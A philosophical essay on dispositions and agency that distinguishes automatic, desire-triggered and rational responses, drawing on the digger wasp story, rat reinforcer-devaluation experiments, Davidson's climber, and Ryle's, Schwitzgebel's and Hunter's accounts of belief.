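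This is a serious problem for the boundary Burge wants. But it leaves open whether a whole organism can do something without wanting to, and Pollon himself defends a version of the idea that it can. He examines a single-celled alga, *Chlamydomonas*, and a tiny crustacean, *Daphnia*. Each uses several kinds of sensory information to move towards the place that best balances its conflicting needs. He describes this without assuming that they represent anything, and so without assuming that they have desires.

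"Automatic" therefore shouldn't suggest a single fixed reaction to a single stimulus. Fermín Fulda similarly argues that single-celled organisms are too adaptable to be mere machines, though they can't respond to rational norms in the open-ended way that thinking creatures can. They may be hard to describe partly because philosophers usually start from intentional human action. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, suggests that taking such action as the model makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency.

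### Breathing, sneezing, blushing and changing gear

Breathing continues during sleep, so it doesn't need a desire. But people can control their breathing much more than their digestion. A swimmer times her breaths to fit her strokes, and a patient breathes in deeply because his doctor asks him to. These breaths are voluntary, even though the patient would have breathed anyway. This suggests that he has both an automatic disposition to breathe and an ability to breathe on purpose, which use the same muscles.

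Suppose the swimmer holds her breath for as long as she can and finally gasps. She wanted air, and that desire may have hastened the gasp, but she didn't need the desire in order to breathe. If she had fainted first, her breathing would normally have started again whether or not she wanted air.

People can sometimes stop a sneeze, but they usually can't start one directly. A man at a concert feels a sneeze coming and stops it by pressing a finger under his nose. He still has the tickle and the disposition to sneeze, but he has masked the disposition, as padding masks the fragility of a glass. Pressing his finger there is an action, but it doesn't follow that a sneeze he fails to stop is also an action.

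Rigato (2019), in *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, arranges human behaviour on a scale from automatic movements to elaborate decisions, based on what each is like for the person. She argues that proper action begins where the person intervenes in the process that leads from her mental states to the movement, by using her power to form intentions. The man at the concert intervenes in this way when he suppresses the sneeze, but he can't do so if he doesn't notice it coming.

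Now suppose he wants to sneeze so he can escape a dull conversation, and secretly sniffs some pepper. He wouldn't have sneezed if he hadn't wanted to, so by the test we have been using, the sneeze seems to depend on his will.

The test goes wrong here because it does not distinguish between two kinds of control. Someone controls the *conditions* of a manifestation if she can bring about or prevent the stimulus. She controls *whether the manifestation occurs* if, given the stimulus, what happens still depends on what she wants. The man controlled the conditions when he reached for the pepper. But if we keep the pepper in his nose and change only his desire, he will probably still sneeze. Similarly, a cook who stirs salt into a pan controls the conditions of its dissolving, but we would not call the dissolving voluntary for that reason. So when we ask whether a response would have happened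 without the desire, we should hold the stimulus fixed.

Blushing shows that an automatic response can depend on sophisticated thoughts. A boy blushes when his teacher reads out his love poem, because he realises what his classmates will think. He can't blush, or stop blushing, just by deciding to. At best he can control the conditions, by keeping his poems at home or trying to think about something else.

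His blushing also depends on a desire. If he didn't care what his classmates thought, he might not blush at all, and wanting desperately not to blush may make it worse. I think the blush is still automatic, because although the boy wants his classmates' good opinion, he doesn't blush *in order to* get it. A desire-triggered response serves the desire that triggers it, or at least the subject produces it as a way of getting what he wants. A desire may also help cause an automatic response, but the response isn't aimed at satisfying that desire.

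People have to learn to change gear, but a practised driver can do it while arguing about politics. Reid would call it mechanical because he classed habit with instinct. But she is driving because she wants to get home, and if she decided to stop for petrol, her hands and feet would move differently. That general desire seems to control the habit even when she has no separate desire about the clutch.

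The habit can also operate without that control. Suppose she borrows a car with automatic transmission and, as she slows down, her left foot stamps on a clutch pedal that isn't there. She knows there is no clutch and has no wish to stamp on anything. That movement is automatic, although it comes from the same training as her successful gear changes. We therefore have to classify each movement separately, by asking whether it would have happened if she had wanted something else. Knowing how she acquired the habit or whether she pays attention to it isn't enough.

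### The digger wasp

The best-known example of supposedly automatic behaviour in animals comes from the digger wasp *Sphex*. A female drags a paralysed cricket, which will be food for her young, to the edge of her burrow. She leaves it there, goes inside as if to check that all is well, and comes back out to fetch it. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and goes in again. According to the usual story, she never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in, and one wasp repeated the procedure forty times.

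Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour like this, which seems intelligent but is mechanical. Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years, including to discuss the fear that we might be sphexish ourselves.

Keijzer's *The Sphex story* (2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did repeat the trick forty times on one wasp, and she went down alone every time. But when he tried it on another colony of the same species, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three attempts and dragged it straight in. Other wasps in the colony did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, at another site, the wasps went down alone every time.

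Later observers also got mixed results. George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists, tested a wasp that hunted grasshoppers, and on each of the days they describe, it dragged its prey straight in after fewer than ten trials. Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test, of 31 wasps, in 1985. She moved each wasp's prey to as many as fifteen positions, between two and eight centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop by pulling the prey in, and five gave up looking for it. The other four did not finish for other reasons.

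The repetition is therefore real and fairly common, but not universal, and it may not be as stupid as it looks. Brockmann thought that wasps go back in because prey can easily get stuck if they pull it in backwards. Walter Teschner found that some related wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they have to learn another way of turning before they can skip it. The visit has a function in ordinary conditions, and the experimenter makes it look pointless.

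Keijzer blames much of the misunderstanding on Dean Wooldridge, an engineer whose 1963 book on the brain became the standard source for philosophers. One of Wooldridge's general references tells Fabre's story and, in the same paragraph, reports that the Peckhams' wasp eventually dragged her prey in. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result and didn't name Fabre, which made the story harder to check. Philosophers went on repeating his version as a fact about all *Sphex* wasps.

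Keijzer suggests the story survives partly because it suits opposing views of the mind. People who think minds are more than matter can use it to separate insects from people, while materialists can use it to suggest that people are complicated machines too. He also suspects we stop seeing the wasp as an agent because the experimenter seems to have complete control over her. These are hypotheses about why people like the story, and the case against it doesn't depend on them.

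His criticism undermines the claim that the wasp's behaviour is rigid, but it doesn't show that she wants anything. A simple mechanism could break the loop if each repetition made the next visit a little less likely. Endless repetition wouldn't have shown that she lacked desires either. She might want the cricket in her burrow and know only one way of getting it there, just as a man who wants to get into his house might keep trying the same key in a jammed lock.

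Moving the cricket changes what the wasp has to do to get it. To find out whether she acts because she wants the cricket, we would have to make it less attractive to her and see whether she still tried to get it. Psychologists test rats this way by spoiling a food the rats have learned to work for.

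## Desire-triggered dispositions: doing something because one wants to

A man switches on the kettle because he wants tea. His desire sets off a disposition he already had, much as a knock sets off the fragility of a glass, and he would have left the kettle alone if he hadn't wanted tea. So it seems easy to describe a desire-triggered disposition with a conditional that mentions a desire. Many philosophers hoped that a conditional of this kind would also explain what it is to be able to do something:

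> S can do A if and only if S would do A if S wanted to.

Here S is a person and A is an action. The analysis of ability in terms of trying is closely related to this one. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace the idea to David Hume in 1748 and name G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer among those who developed it.

This analysis was attractive because it seemed to reconcile free will with determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Suppose that events before a woman's birth settled that she would stay at home last night. She could still have gone out, according to the analysis, provided that she would have gone out if she had wanted to. That may well be true, even if it was inevitable that she wanted to stay in.

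The analysis works well when something stops people from doing what they want. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, borrows the case of Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair and watches a child drown. However much Ben wants to save the child, he will stay in the chair, so the analysis correctly implies that he can't save her.

The word "wanted" raises difficulties. A dieter may want a second slice of cake, be perfectly able to take it, and leave it because she would rather lose weight. Changing "wanted to" to "wanted to more than anything else" could deal with her case, but not with that of J. L. Austin's golfer, who misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it, although he wanted nothing more at the time. Moore's version used "chose" instead of "wanted", and Kittle explains that later philosophers largely settled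 on "tried".

The example of the man who is too terrified of snakes even to try to pick one up suggests a deeper objection, which Keith Lehrer published in 1968. It applies whichever verb the conditional uses. In Kittle's version of Lehrer's example, Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets, and someone offers him a bowl of them. Larry's arm works normally, and he would take a sweet if he wanted one. But his aversion makes him unable to want one, and we can stipulate that he could only take one by wanting to. It seems to follow that he can't take a sweet, even though the conditional is true of him.

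The analysis is right about Ben because the ropes would still stop him from swimming if he wanted to. It is wrong about Larry because his aversion stops him from wanting a sweet, so when we imagine him wanting one, we imagine him without the aversion.

Larry has the general ability to pick up small objects, so a defender could say that he *can* take a sweet, in the sense in which a tennis player can serve when she is miles from the nearest court. But Moore was trying to explain the sense of "can" that matters for free will. If someone complained that Larry had rudely refused a sweet, and his excuse was that he couldn't take it, pointing out that his arm works would not answer that excuse. Vetter and Jaster argue that the newer theories, which treat abilities as dispositions triggered by trying, inherit some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

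We could add the requirement that S can want to do A. But this uses "can" to explain "can". If we apply the analysis again, Larry can want a sweet provided that he would want one if he wanted to want one. Perhaps he does wish he liked sweets and still doesn't want one.

In 1967, Roderick Chisholm suggested adding a different requirement, roughly that nothing at the time causally guarantees that the person won't undertake the action. This excludes Larry, because his aversion guarantees that he won't. But if determinism is true, something guarantees this whenever a person doesn't undertake an action, so nobody is ever able to do anything they don't undertake. Anyone who hoped to reconcile free will with determinism would have to reject Chisholm's requirement.

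The conditional works better as a description of a desire-triggered disposition than as an analysis of "can". Larry is disposed to take a red sweet if he wants one. But he has no say over whether he wants one, and the conditional does not describe that.

### The climber's loosened grip

A person's desire can lead to the very thing he wanted without his having acted on it. In 1973 Donald Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls.

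The climber wanted to be rid of the weight, and this desire caused his grip to loosen, which gave him what he wanted. Without the desire, he would have held on. Yet he didn't let go *in order to* be rid of the weight, and it would be a serious mistake to convict him of murder. Like the blush of a schoolboy whose teacher reads out his love poem, the loosening is partly caused by a desire but isn't a means to anything.

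The case was awkward for Davidson because of a theory he had published ten years earlier. A person often has several reasons for doing something and acts on only one of them. For example, a man who wanted both to see his friends and to annoy his wife might have gone to a party for just one of those reasons. Davidson argued that the reason why he went must be the one that caused him to go. The climber's case doesn't refute this, since Davidson offered only necessary conditions, as Di Nucci points out, and the reason on which a person acts may still have to be a cause. But something more is needed, and Brewer uses the case to argue for a further condition, beyond the requirements that a desire or belief should cause what the person does and give her a reason to do it.

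Philosophers call the route from the climber's desire to his loosened grip a *deviant causal chain*. Such chains can also end in something a person does on purpose. In *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, Schroeder (2019) describes telling an acquaintance that he half intends to go cycling in the summer. This prompts the acquaintance to tell him how badly the local bicycle shop is doing, and he buys a bicycle there out of pity for the owner. His wish to go cycling caused the purchase, but it wasn't why he made it.

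The natural response is that a desire has to cause the action *in the right way*. We might explain the right way by considering what the climber would have done if dropping the other man had required a different movement, such as squeezing a clip. If he were acting on his desire, he would squeeze it, but if he were only nervous, his hand would still loosen and the other man would stay on the rope. The test is also useful for animals. A cat that wants a bird changes course when the bird moves, which suggests that her desire is guiding her movements and didn't merely start them.

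The test is not a definition, however. Christopher Peacocke imagined an expert who reads a man's intentions from his brain and stimulates the man's nerves so that his body does whatever he intends. The movements would change whenever the man needed them to, but it is doubtful that he would be making them. Davidson came to think it hopeless to specify the right way for a desire to cause an action, and Keil defends him in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*

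### Desires as dispositions

John Hyman (2013), in *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains*, thinks that philosophers have looked for the answer in the wrong place because they treat causation as a law-governed relation between events. He blames this theory, along with a poor understanding of dispositions, for the long dispute about whether desires cause actions. In his view, a desire is a disposition, and an intentional action manifests it. If the climber had let go in order to be rid of the weight, his letting go would have manifested his desire, but in fact the loosening of his grip was only a side effect of that desire.

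Hyman supports this with a case in which a man takes a sleeping drug before driving. The drug makes him drowsy, he crashes, and the crash knocks him unconscious. The drug caused his unconsciousness, which is the kind of effect sleeping drugs have, but his unconsciousness did not manifest the drug's power to send people to sleep. So the distinction between causing something and being manifested in it applies to drugs as well as desires. If Hyman is right, the climber's case gives us no special reason to look for a missing mental ingredient.

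This doesn't explain how to distinguish a manifestation from a side effect. Buckareff (2016), reviewing Hyman's later book *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, reports that for Hyman the difference cannot be reduced to any sequence of events. Buckareff finds the approach promising but complains that many details are missing. Hyman has done more to show that the problem also arises for other dispositions than to solve it. That is still an achievement, because nobody concludes from the car crash that sleeping drugs don't cause sleep, and the climber example is likewise no reason to deny that people's desires cause their actions.

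Schroeder disagrees with almost all of this. When his neighbour at dinner asks for the salt, he passes it without feeling any desire to oblige her. He thinks that calling his willingness a disposition that lasted a few seconds explains nothing, because we mention a disposition to show that an action belongs to a regular pattern. For example, a stingy man who once gives a beggar £50 doesn't manifest a generous disposition.

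But a disposition can be brief. A wire that is live for only a second would still, during that second, conduct electricity to anything suitable that touched it. Similarly, if the stingy man wanted to help this beggar, he would presumably have crossed the road to do it, or gone to a cash machine if his wallet had been empty. The pattern consists of what he would have done, so he doesn't have to help again next week.

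Schroeder's objection is more damaging when the only evidence for a desire is the action it is supposed to explain. He compares this to saying that a fence blew down because it was such that the storm would blow it down. He accepts that a desire can be a cause if we can identify it independently, for instance if the agent was already anxious to please his neighbour because he hoped to borrow money from her.

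His own account, which comes from Wittgenstein, is that a person's reason for an action is what he could sincerely answer if asked why he was doing it. This fits many ordinary cases. A man who buys a bicycle may want to go cycling, to support the shop and to look sporting in front of his neighbours. He may have no idea which desire did most to cause the purchase, yet still be able to say why he bought the bicycle. But a cat can't tell us why she is stalking a bird, so the account doesn't help with animals. It also treats a man's sincere answer as final. If he says he bought the bicycle for touring but only ever rides it up and down his street, his neighbours may have a better idea of his reason than he does.

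### Desires that no action could fulfil

Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, points out that people often want things that no action could bring about. It is hard to see how they could if a desire is a disposition to act. They want the past to have been different, or the sun to shine on some remote date. A bereaved person wants someone back and knows that nothing can be done. Milligan doesn't base his argument on grief, because grief usually does dispose people to act, though not in ways that could satisfy the desire.

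His main example is a man whose best friend has written a paper claiming that a strange substance on a distant planet is nothing but water. The man has no interest in the planet, but he wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the paper, he wants the substance to be water. He can't make it water, and he isn't frustrated by this or disposed to gaze sadly at the night sky. His desire is still sincere because he cares about his friend.

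One reply is that he *would* act if he believed there was something he could do. Milligan thinks this makes the idea of a stimulus too broad. Without some limit, he says, we would all be disposed to create universes, since perhaps we would do so if we became gods with that job. But coming to believe something is a much smaller change than becoming a god. Milligan also allows that beliefs can be part of a stimulus, as when someone applauds an opera because she believes it has ended. It is hard to see why her belief should count but a belief that one could help a friend should not.

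Galen Strawson, whose view Milligan defends, has a case that avoids this reply. In *Mental Reality* he describes the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who think and feel but are by nature incapable of any behaviour. They care about the weather and hope for particular kinds. Giving them a belief about how to bring on rain wouldn't lead them to act, because they can't.

We could instead give desires a wider range of manifestations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone with a desire tends to feel, think and act in certain ways. If Nora wants tea and doesn't get any, she will typically go on feeling the urge for it. Similarly, Milligan's man would be pleased to hear that his friend was right, and a Weather Watcher might feel glad when the rain came. Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some assumptions behind objections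 to dispositional theories of desire. But anyone who widens the range of manifestations to include feelings and thoughts has given up the claim that every desire is a disposition to act.

Alvarez, in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, doubts the theory for a different reason, that desires seem to differ in an important way from the dispositions of inanimate things. A glass can be fragile without ever showing it. In a later chapter she argues that a person has a desire only if it has already shown itself in some way, although a cheer or a private feeling is enough. The Atheist Ethicist blog post *Desires 2008* (2018) quotes this claim and objects to it. It describes a species that has evolved to fear spiders, some of whose young grow up on a planet without any. The blogger argues that these young surely have an aversion to spiders all along, since they would recoil from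 the first one they saw.

Alvarez could answer that they are only disposed to *acquire* an aversion. A man who has never heard of olives doesn't want one now, even if he would want another as soon as he tasted his first. Wanting something is different from being disposed to come to want it, and the difference affects what rats do.

We can still speak of desire-triggered dispositions despite these difficulties. By definition, a creature manifests them when it acts because it wants something, so we need to consider only desires that lead to action and can set aside the Weather Watchers' hopes. But Schroeder's demand for independent evidence still applies. To know whether a rat presses a lever *because* it wants food, we need evidence of the desire besides the pressing itself.

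### Spoiling the food

Psychologists can change what a rat wants without changing what it has learned about pressing a lever. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports two experiments with hungry rats. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, and they also received another kind that didn't depend on pressing. The researchers then turned some rats against the food they had worked for, and others against the free food, by injecting them with lithium chloride to make them ill after they ate it. When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got food for it, those that had turned against the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

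Each part of the design excludes a simpler explanation. Pressing the lever produced no food in the final test, so the rats had to rely on what they already knew and could not learn on the spot that the lever now gave them something nasty. Both groups had been ill and had turned against a food, so a difference between them could not be due to illness making one group sluggish or putting it off eating altogether.

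So the rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing the lever produces this food and that this food is bad. We would expect this if they pressed because they wanted the food. The result is also the independent evidence that Schroeder asks for, since the researchers changed the desire without using the lever and then saw the pressing change.

In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla taught rats two actions, each of which produced a different food, and then spoiled one of the foods. The rats did less of the action that had produced the spoiled food and kept up the other. This makes it less plausible that rats press a lever less eagerly for disgusting food simply because the lever reminds them of the food. The thought of each food might still trigger the action that goes with it. But Lynn Hammond showed in 1980 that rats also press less if food starts to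 arrive just as often when they don't press. The food is as good as ever in that case, so rats seem to be sensitive to whether pressing makes a difference.

We can't conclude that rats have beliefs in the sense that people do, but the evidence is much better than any we have for the digger wasp. A wasp that pulls her cricket straight in after several interruptions might only be getting tired of visiting the burrow first, whereas the rat's pressing depends on what it is pressing for.

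Rats don't always press less for food when they are less hungry. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for food pellets, then made them less hungry and tested them without food. The change in hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets while they weren't hungry. Likewise, rats that learn to press while they are full don't press more when they are hungry unless they have tried the food in that state.

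The usual explanation is that a rat learns how good a food is when it is hungry, and when it is full, only by eating the food in each state. So wanting these pellets isn't the same as needing food, and the need affects the desire only through experience. The full rat is like the man who has never tasted an olive. It is disposed to come to want the pellets less, but it doesn't want them less yet. Anyone trying a similar test on the wasp would therefore have to make sure she had discovered that the cricket was spoiled before concluding anything from her dragging it home.

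### When pressing becomes a habit

Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that the effect depends on how much the rats have practised. After they came to dislike the food, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food.

López, Soto and Bura (2016) summarise the standard interpretation that with enough training the pressing becomes a habit. At first the rat presses to get the food, which psychologists call *goal-directed* behaviour. Later the lever and its surroundings trigger the pressing directly, and the value of the food no longer matters. But López and colleagues also cite Colwill and Triola (2002), who found that rats' behaviour still depended on the value of the food even after extended training, so practice doesn't always produce a habit.

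The habitual rat resembles the driver whose left foot stamps on a clutch that isn't there, but the evidence doesn't quite show that the rat's pressing has become automatic. Although the rat no longer wants *those pellets*, it is still hungry, and a general desire for food might be keeping the habit going, as the driver's wish to get home keeps her changing gear. To show that the pressing was automatic, we would have to know that the rat would press without wanting any food at all.

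A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty suggested that people acquire habits in the same way. Volunteers pressed buttons to earn snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days did not.

Other researchers have struggled to find this effect. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five experiments in which longer training did not make healthy people less responsive to a change in the value of what they were working for. Eva Pool and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered experiment across four laboratories and again found no statistical evidence that the amount of training mattered overall. In a further analysis, they found signs that training might make people with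 low levels of stress more habitual, while people with high levels were habitual from the start. They hadn't planned this analysis, so its result needs to be tested in another experiment.

These results are poor evidence that people lack habits. A few days of pressing buttons is very little practice compared with years of driving, and volunteers in a laboratory are probably paying more attention than they would at home. They may also have habits that don't show, and Robert Hardwick and colleagues found evidence for this in 2019. They taught people which key to press for each of several symbols, then changed some of the keys. People who had practised for days usually pressed the new key if they had time to prepare, but tended to press the old one when they had to answer very quickly.

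This suggests that the practised response was ready all along and that people held it back when they had time. If so, laboratory experiments that seemed not to produce habits may have produced them but given people time to correct themselves. But this experiment changed which key was correct and didn't make any reward less attractive, so it can't show that this is why the other experiments failed.

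### Asking whether to act on a desire

A rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled food is acting on what it wants and what it has learned about how to get it. If its desires conflict, perhaps because the lever also gives it a shock, it presumably acts on the stronger one. If this is all the rat does, and it cannot consider *whether* to act on its strongest desire, it isn't obvious what it is missing.

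An animal that acts on desire can hold back, at least in one sense. When someone threatens to beat Reid's hungry dog, it leaves the meat alone because its fear is stronger than its hunger. The rat's desires can also change, since a bout of illness was enough to put it off its food.

Suppose a man starts a course of steroids and is ravenous an hour after lunch. His doctor tells him that the tablets are causing his hunger. He is still just as hungry, and the biscuits in the cupboard look as good as before. But he may conclude that his hunger is no longer a good guide to whether he needs to eat, and leave the biscuits there. The doctor has given him a reason to distrust his desire for the biscuits without telling him anything new about the biscuits themselves.

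If we gave a rat a drug with the same effect, it would presumably press the lever more. If it discovered that eating after the drug made it ill, it would press less, but that would be because it wanted to avoid illness or no longer liked the food. A rat that can't ask whether to act on its hunger can't treat the fact that a drug caused its hunger as a reason to ignore the hunger.

The man decides what to do by considering whether his hunger is worth satisfying, which the rat can't do. This difference remains even if, as a sceptic will say, the man also does what he most wants, and his desire to stay slim is simply stronger than his desire for a biscuit. Harry Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

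A person who can ask whether a desire or aversion is a good reason to act may still be unable to act on the answer. Larry, for example, can ask whether his aversion to red sweets is a good reason to refuse one. He may decide that the aversion is silly and that it would be polite to accept, and still be unable to take the sweet.

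## Rational dispositions: acting and believing for reasons

A man with a walking stick gets on a bus, and a woman stands up and he takes her seat. He needs it, so there is a good reason for her to stand. But she may be standing because the next stop is hers. In that case her behaviour accords with the reason, but she doesn't act for it.

She could know about the reason and still not act for it. She could see the man, realise that he needs a seat, and stand only because she wants to get off. Even if the reason causes her to stand, she may not be standing for that reason. Suppose someone once attacked her with a stick, and the sight of the man's stick makes her jump to her feet. The stick shows that he needs the seat and causes her to stand, but she isn't giving the seat up to him, just as Davidson's climber isn't letting go of the rope in order to get rid of the weight.

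We can learn more about why she stood by imagining that the reasons were different. If the seat next to hers had been empty, she would probably have stayed seated if she was standing for the man's sake, but she would still have stood if she was getting off. This is only evidence, because she might have had both reasons and acted on just one of them.

Ryle describes a drunkard at a chessboard who makes the one move that upsets his opponent's plan. There is an excellent reason to make that move, but the spectators attribute it to luck if most of his other moves break the rules. To know whether someone acted for a reason, we usually have to consider what else they do or would do.

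### The regress of reasoning

Ryle argued that if acting intelligently always required reasoning first, nobody could ever do it. He called the view that it does the "intellectualist legend". Applied to the woman who gave up her seat, the view is that she acted for a reason because she first told herself that the man needed a seat and that people who need seats should have them.

Suppose that an action is intelligent only if an earlier act of thinking guided it. People can also think well or badly. For example, the woman could have thought about the man's hat, which wouldn't have helped her decide whether to stand. So her thinking must have been intelligent too, and by the same supposition, an even earlier act of thinking must have guided it. She would have to finish an endless series of thoughts before she could get up.

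The argument has the same form as Ryle's argument against volitions. It shows only that some intelligent acts need no earlier act of thinking, and that these may include acts of thinking themselves. This is consistent with people sometimes thinking before they act, and with such thinking being useful.

A similar regress threatens reasoning even when no action follows from it. Lewis Carroll published the original version in 1895, as a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise about the sides of a triangle. Suppose instead that a skater accepts the first two of these sentences and we want her to accept the third:

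> A. The ice is creaking.
>
> B. If the ice is creaking, it is thin.
>
> Z. The ice is thin.

She says she accepts A and B but doesn't yet see why she should accept Z. We point out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. She agrees and adds this to her list as sentence C, but then asks why she should accept Z on the basis of A, B and C. We can offer her sentence D, "If A, B and C are true, Z must be true", but she can add that to the list as well. She still has to draw the conclusion, however many sentences she accepts.

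Ryle answers both regresses by saying that acting intelligently is doing one thing in a certain way, rather than first thinking and then acting. A skill, which he calls knowing how, makes the action intelligent. To conclude that the ice is thin, the skater needs the ability to infer rather than another fact about what follows from what, and she shows this ability by inferring. Likewise, the woman on the bus can show by standing up that she understands the man's need.

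Ryle's regress argument leaves room for knowledge of facts to guide what people do. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that someone leaving a room shows he knows the door will open if he turns the knob, even though he turns it without saying anything to himself. A person can therefore use knowledge without first consulting it. This seems right, and it means that Ryle's argument counts against the claim that people must rehearse their reasons before acting, but not against the claim that reasons guide them.

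Having a skill doesn't guarantee that a particular performance comes from it. A grandmaster's sleeve might catch a bishop and drag it to the best square. He has the skill and the move accords with the reasons, but he didn't make it for those reasons. So Ryle can point to skill as the difference between acting for reasons and merely acting in accordance with them, but we still have to say when a performance manifests the skill.

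### The skater's belief

The woman on the bus acted on her belief that the man needed her seat, so an account of acting for reasons also needs an account of believing. Ryle treated belief as a disposition. His example is a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin. She is quick to tell herself and others so, she objects when anyone denies it, and she draws conclusions from it. But she is also prone "to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters".

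If we classify her belief by how its manifestations depend on her will, we get a different answer for each manifestation. She skates slowly because she wants to stay dry and has a reason to think she might not. She shudders whether she wants to or not. She concludes that the children shouldn't follow her because she sees that her belief implies this, which isn't quite like either of the others.

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, develops Ryle's idea and allows one belief to manifest in many ways. He compares believing something to being hot-tempered. People associate a hot temper with a cluster of dispositions, such as responding angrily to small provocations and being slow to cool off after a fight. To be hot-tempered is simply to fit this pattern well enough. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a dispositional stereotype and thinks every belief has one.

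Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this is disposed to go to the fridge if he wants a beer and to offer one to a thirsty guest. He is also disposed to feel surprised if he opens the door and finds none, and to infer that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel therefore includes dispositions to behave as well as dispositions to have experiences and draw conclusions, which earlier dispositional accounts tended to neglect. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief.

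Someone may fail to show one of these dispositions and still have the belief. If Joe is stingy, he won't offer his guest a beer or even admit that he has any, but he may still know that it is there. Schwitzgebel says that Joe has an excuse, because his silence gives us no reason to expect him to depart from the rest of the pattern. When the guest leaves, Joe will go to the fridge. If he denied having beer and had no motive to lie, we would suspect that he didn't know about it. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could separate all the excuses from the real exceptions.

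Schwitzgebel's account also handles intermediate cases sensibly. Suppose Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't realise that Budweiser is a beer. He will be surprised if the cans have gone, but he will tell a guest who asks for beer that he has none. Schwitzgebel sees no need to insist that Joe either believes there is beer in the fridge or doesn't. Joe fits part of the pattern, and once we have said which part, there may be nothing more to find out.

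### Belief as a position

Hunter thinks Ryle misidentifies what manifests the skater's belief that the ice is thin. When she skates warily, she exercises her capacity to skate, which she had before she knew anything about this ice. She might skate just as warily because she has a bad knee. Her belief is manifested by the fact that she skates warily *because*, as she sees it, the ice is thin. Hunter makes the same point about saying that the ice is thin, which many philosophers treat as the clearest sign of believing it.

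This is the reasoning behind his example of Tamar, who walks to Covent Garden because there is a Tube station there. Hunter concludes that to believe something is to be in a position to do, think and feel things in the light of it. He agrees that believing isn't an event in the stream of consciousness, and suspects that this is partly why philosophers call beliefs dispositions. But it doesn't follow that beliefs are dispositions. When he took his watch to Tucson, its being there wasn't an event in anyone's consciousness, and the watch didn't acquire a new disposition when it landed.

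A defender of dispositions can accept the point about the bad knee. Schwitzgebel's pattern contains many dispositions, and the woman will lack most of them. She won't warn other skaters, and she will be just as careful on thick ice. Alternatively, the defender could say that the skater who believes the ice is thin is disposed to act *for the reason that the ice is thin*. This may be correct, but it can't explain what believing is to anyone who doesn't already know, since nobody acts for that reason unless she believes that the ice is thin.

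The comparison with places also has a weakness. Flying to London changes Tamar's surroundings, but learning about the station seems to change Tamar herself. She still has the belief when she goes home to Toronto, and she could have it even if the station had closed years ago and there were no fact for her to be near. Hunter answers that a person with a false belief is positioned among possibilities, meaning ways the world could have been. But it is hard to see how Tamar could be closer to a mere possibility than the friend walking beside her is, unless being "closer" is a way of describing a difference between the two women themselves.

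Hunter also compares believing to owning, which helps him more. One person can own a book that another doesn't without anything inside either of them accounting for the difference. But owning something doesn't usually affect what a person does until she finds out that she owns it. An heiress who hasn't heard about her uncle's will keeps taking the bus. A belief affects what someone does without her having to find out that she has it, so in this respect believing is more like having a disposition than like owning something.

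In *Attitudes, Objects, and Norms*, Hunter replies to his critics. The most important objection comes from Daniel Drucker, who says that someone acts in the light of a reason only if the reason partly determines what she does. Hunter replies that being in Toronto makes it possible for him to visit his favourite coffee shop there, but doesn't cause him to visit it. He thinks that a person's beliefs similarly settle which reasons she has. He rejects the idea that a reason causes her to act, but admits that he has no other account of how people act in the light of facts. He says he often suspects that freedom is beyond our theoretical understanding.

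This admission matters because of the problem of the woman on the bus. Suppose Tamar wants to catch a train and visit a good bookshop, and knows that Covent Garden has both a station and a good bookshop. She is in a position to walk there for either reason, and her position is the same whether she walks there only for the bookshop or only for the train. Hunter has explained what makes a reason available to her, but not what makes it the reason she acts on.

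Cats and plants are also harder to separate than Hunter's account suggests. He counts his cat as rational when she runs to her bowl, but not a plant when it bends, because only the cat acts in the light of facts. But he also thinks that plants have wants, because in his sense, to want something is to lack it and need it to be good in some way. A geranium in a dark corner wants light in this sense, as a neglected house wants paint.

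Hunter's terms leave little room for desire-triggered dispositions. In those terms, a geranium wants light but doesn't know it, and a cat knows that she is hungry and so acts rationally. There would be no separate category for a cat that acts because she wants something, without judging whether to act. This is a good reason to keep "want" closer to its ordinary meaning, in which a rat wants food pellets and a geranium doesn't want anything.

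Hunter's claim that rational action is by its nature self-conscious makes it harder for him to include the cat. On his view, someone who acts rationally knows at least something about what she is doing and why. A cat may well be hungry and see her bowl, but it is much less clear that she knows she is hungry or knows why she is running. Hunter says that we struggle to describe her beliefs because our concepts let us draw finer distinctions than she can. This is plausible for her beliefs about food, but it doesn't show that she has any beliefs about herself.

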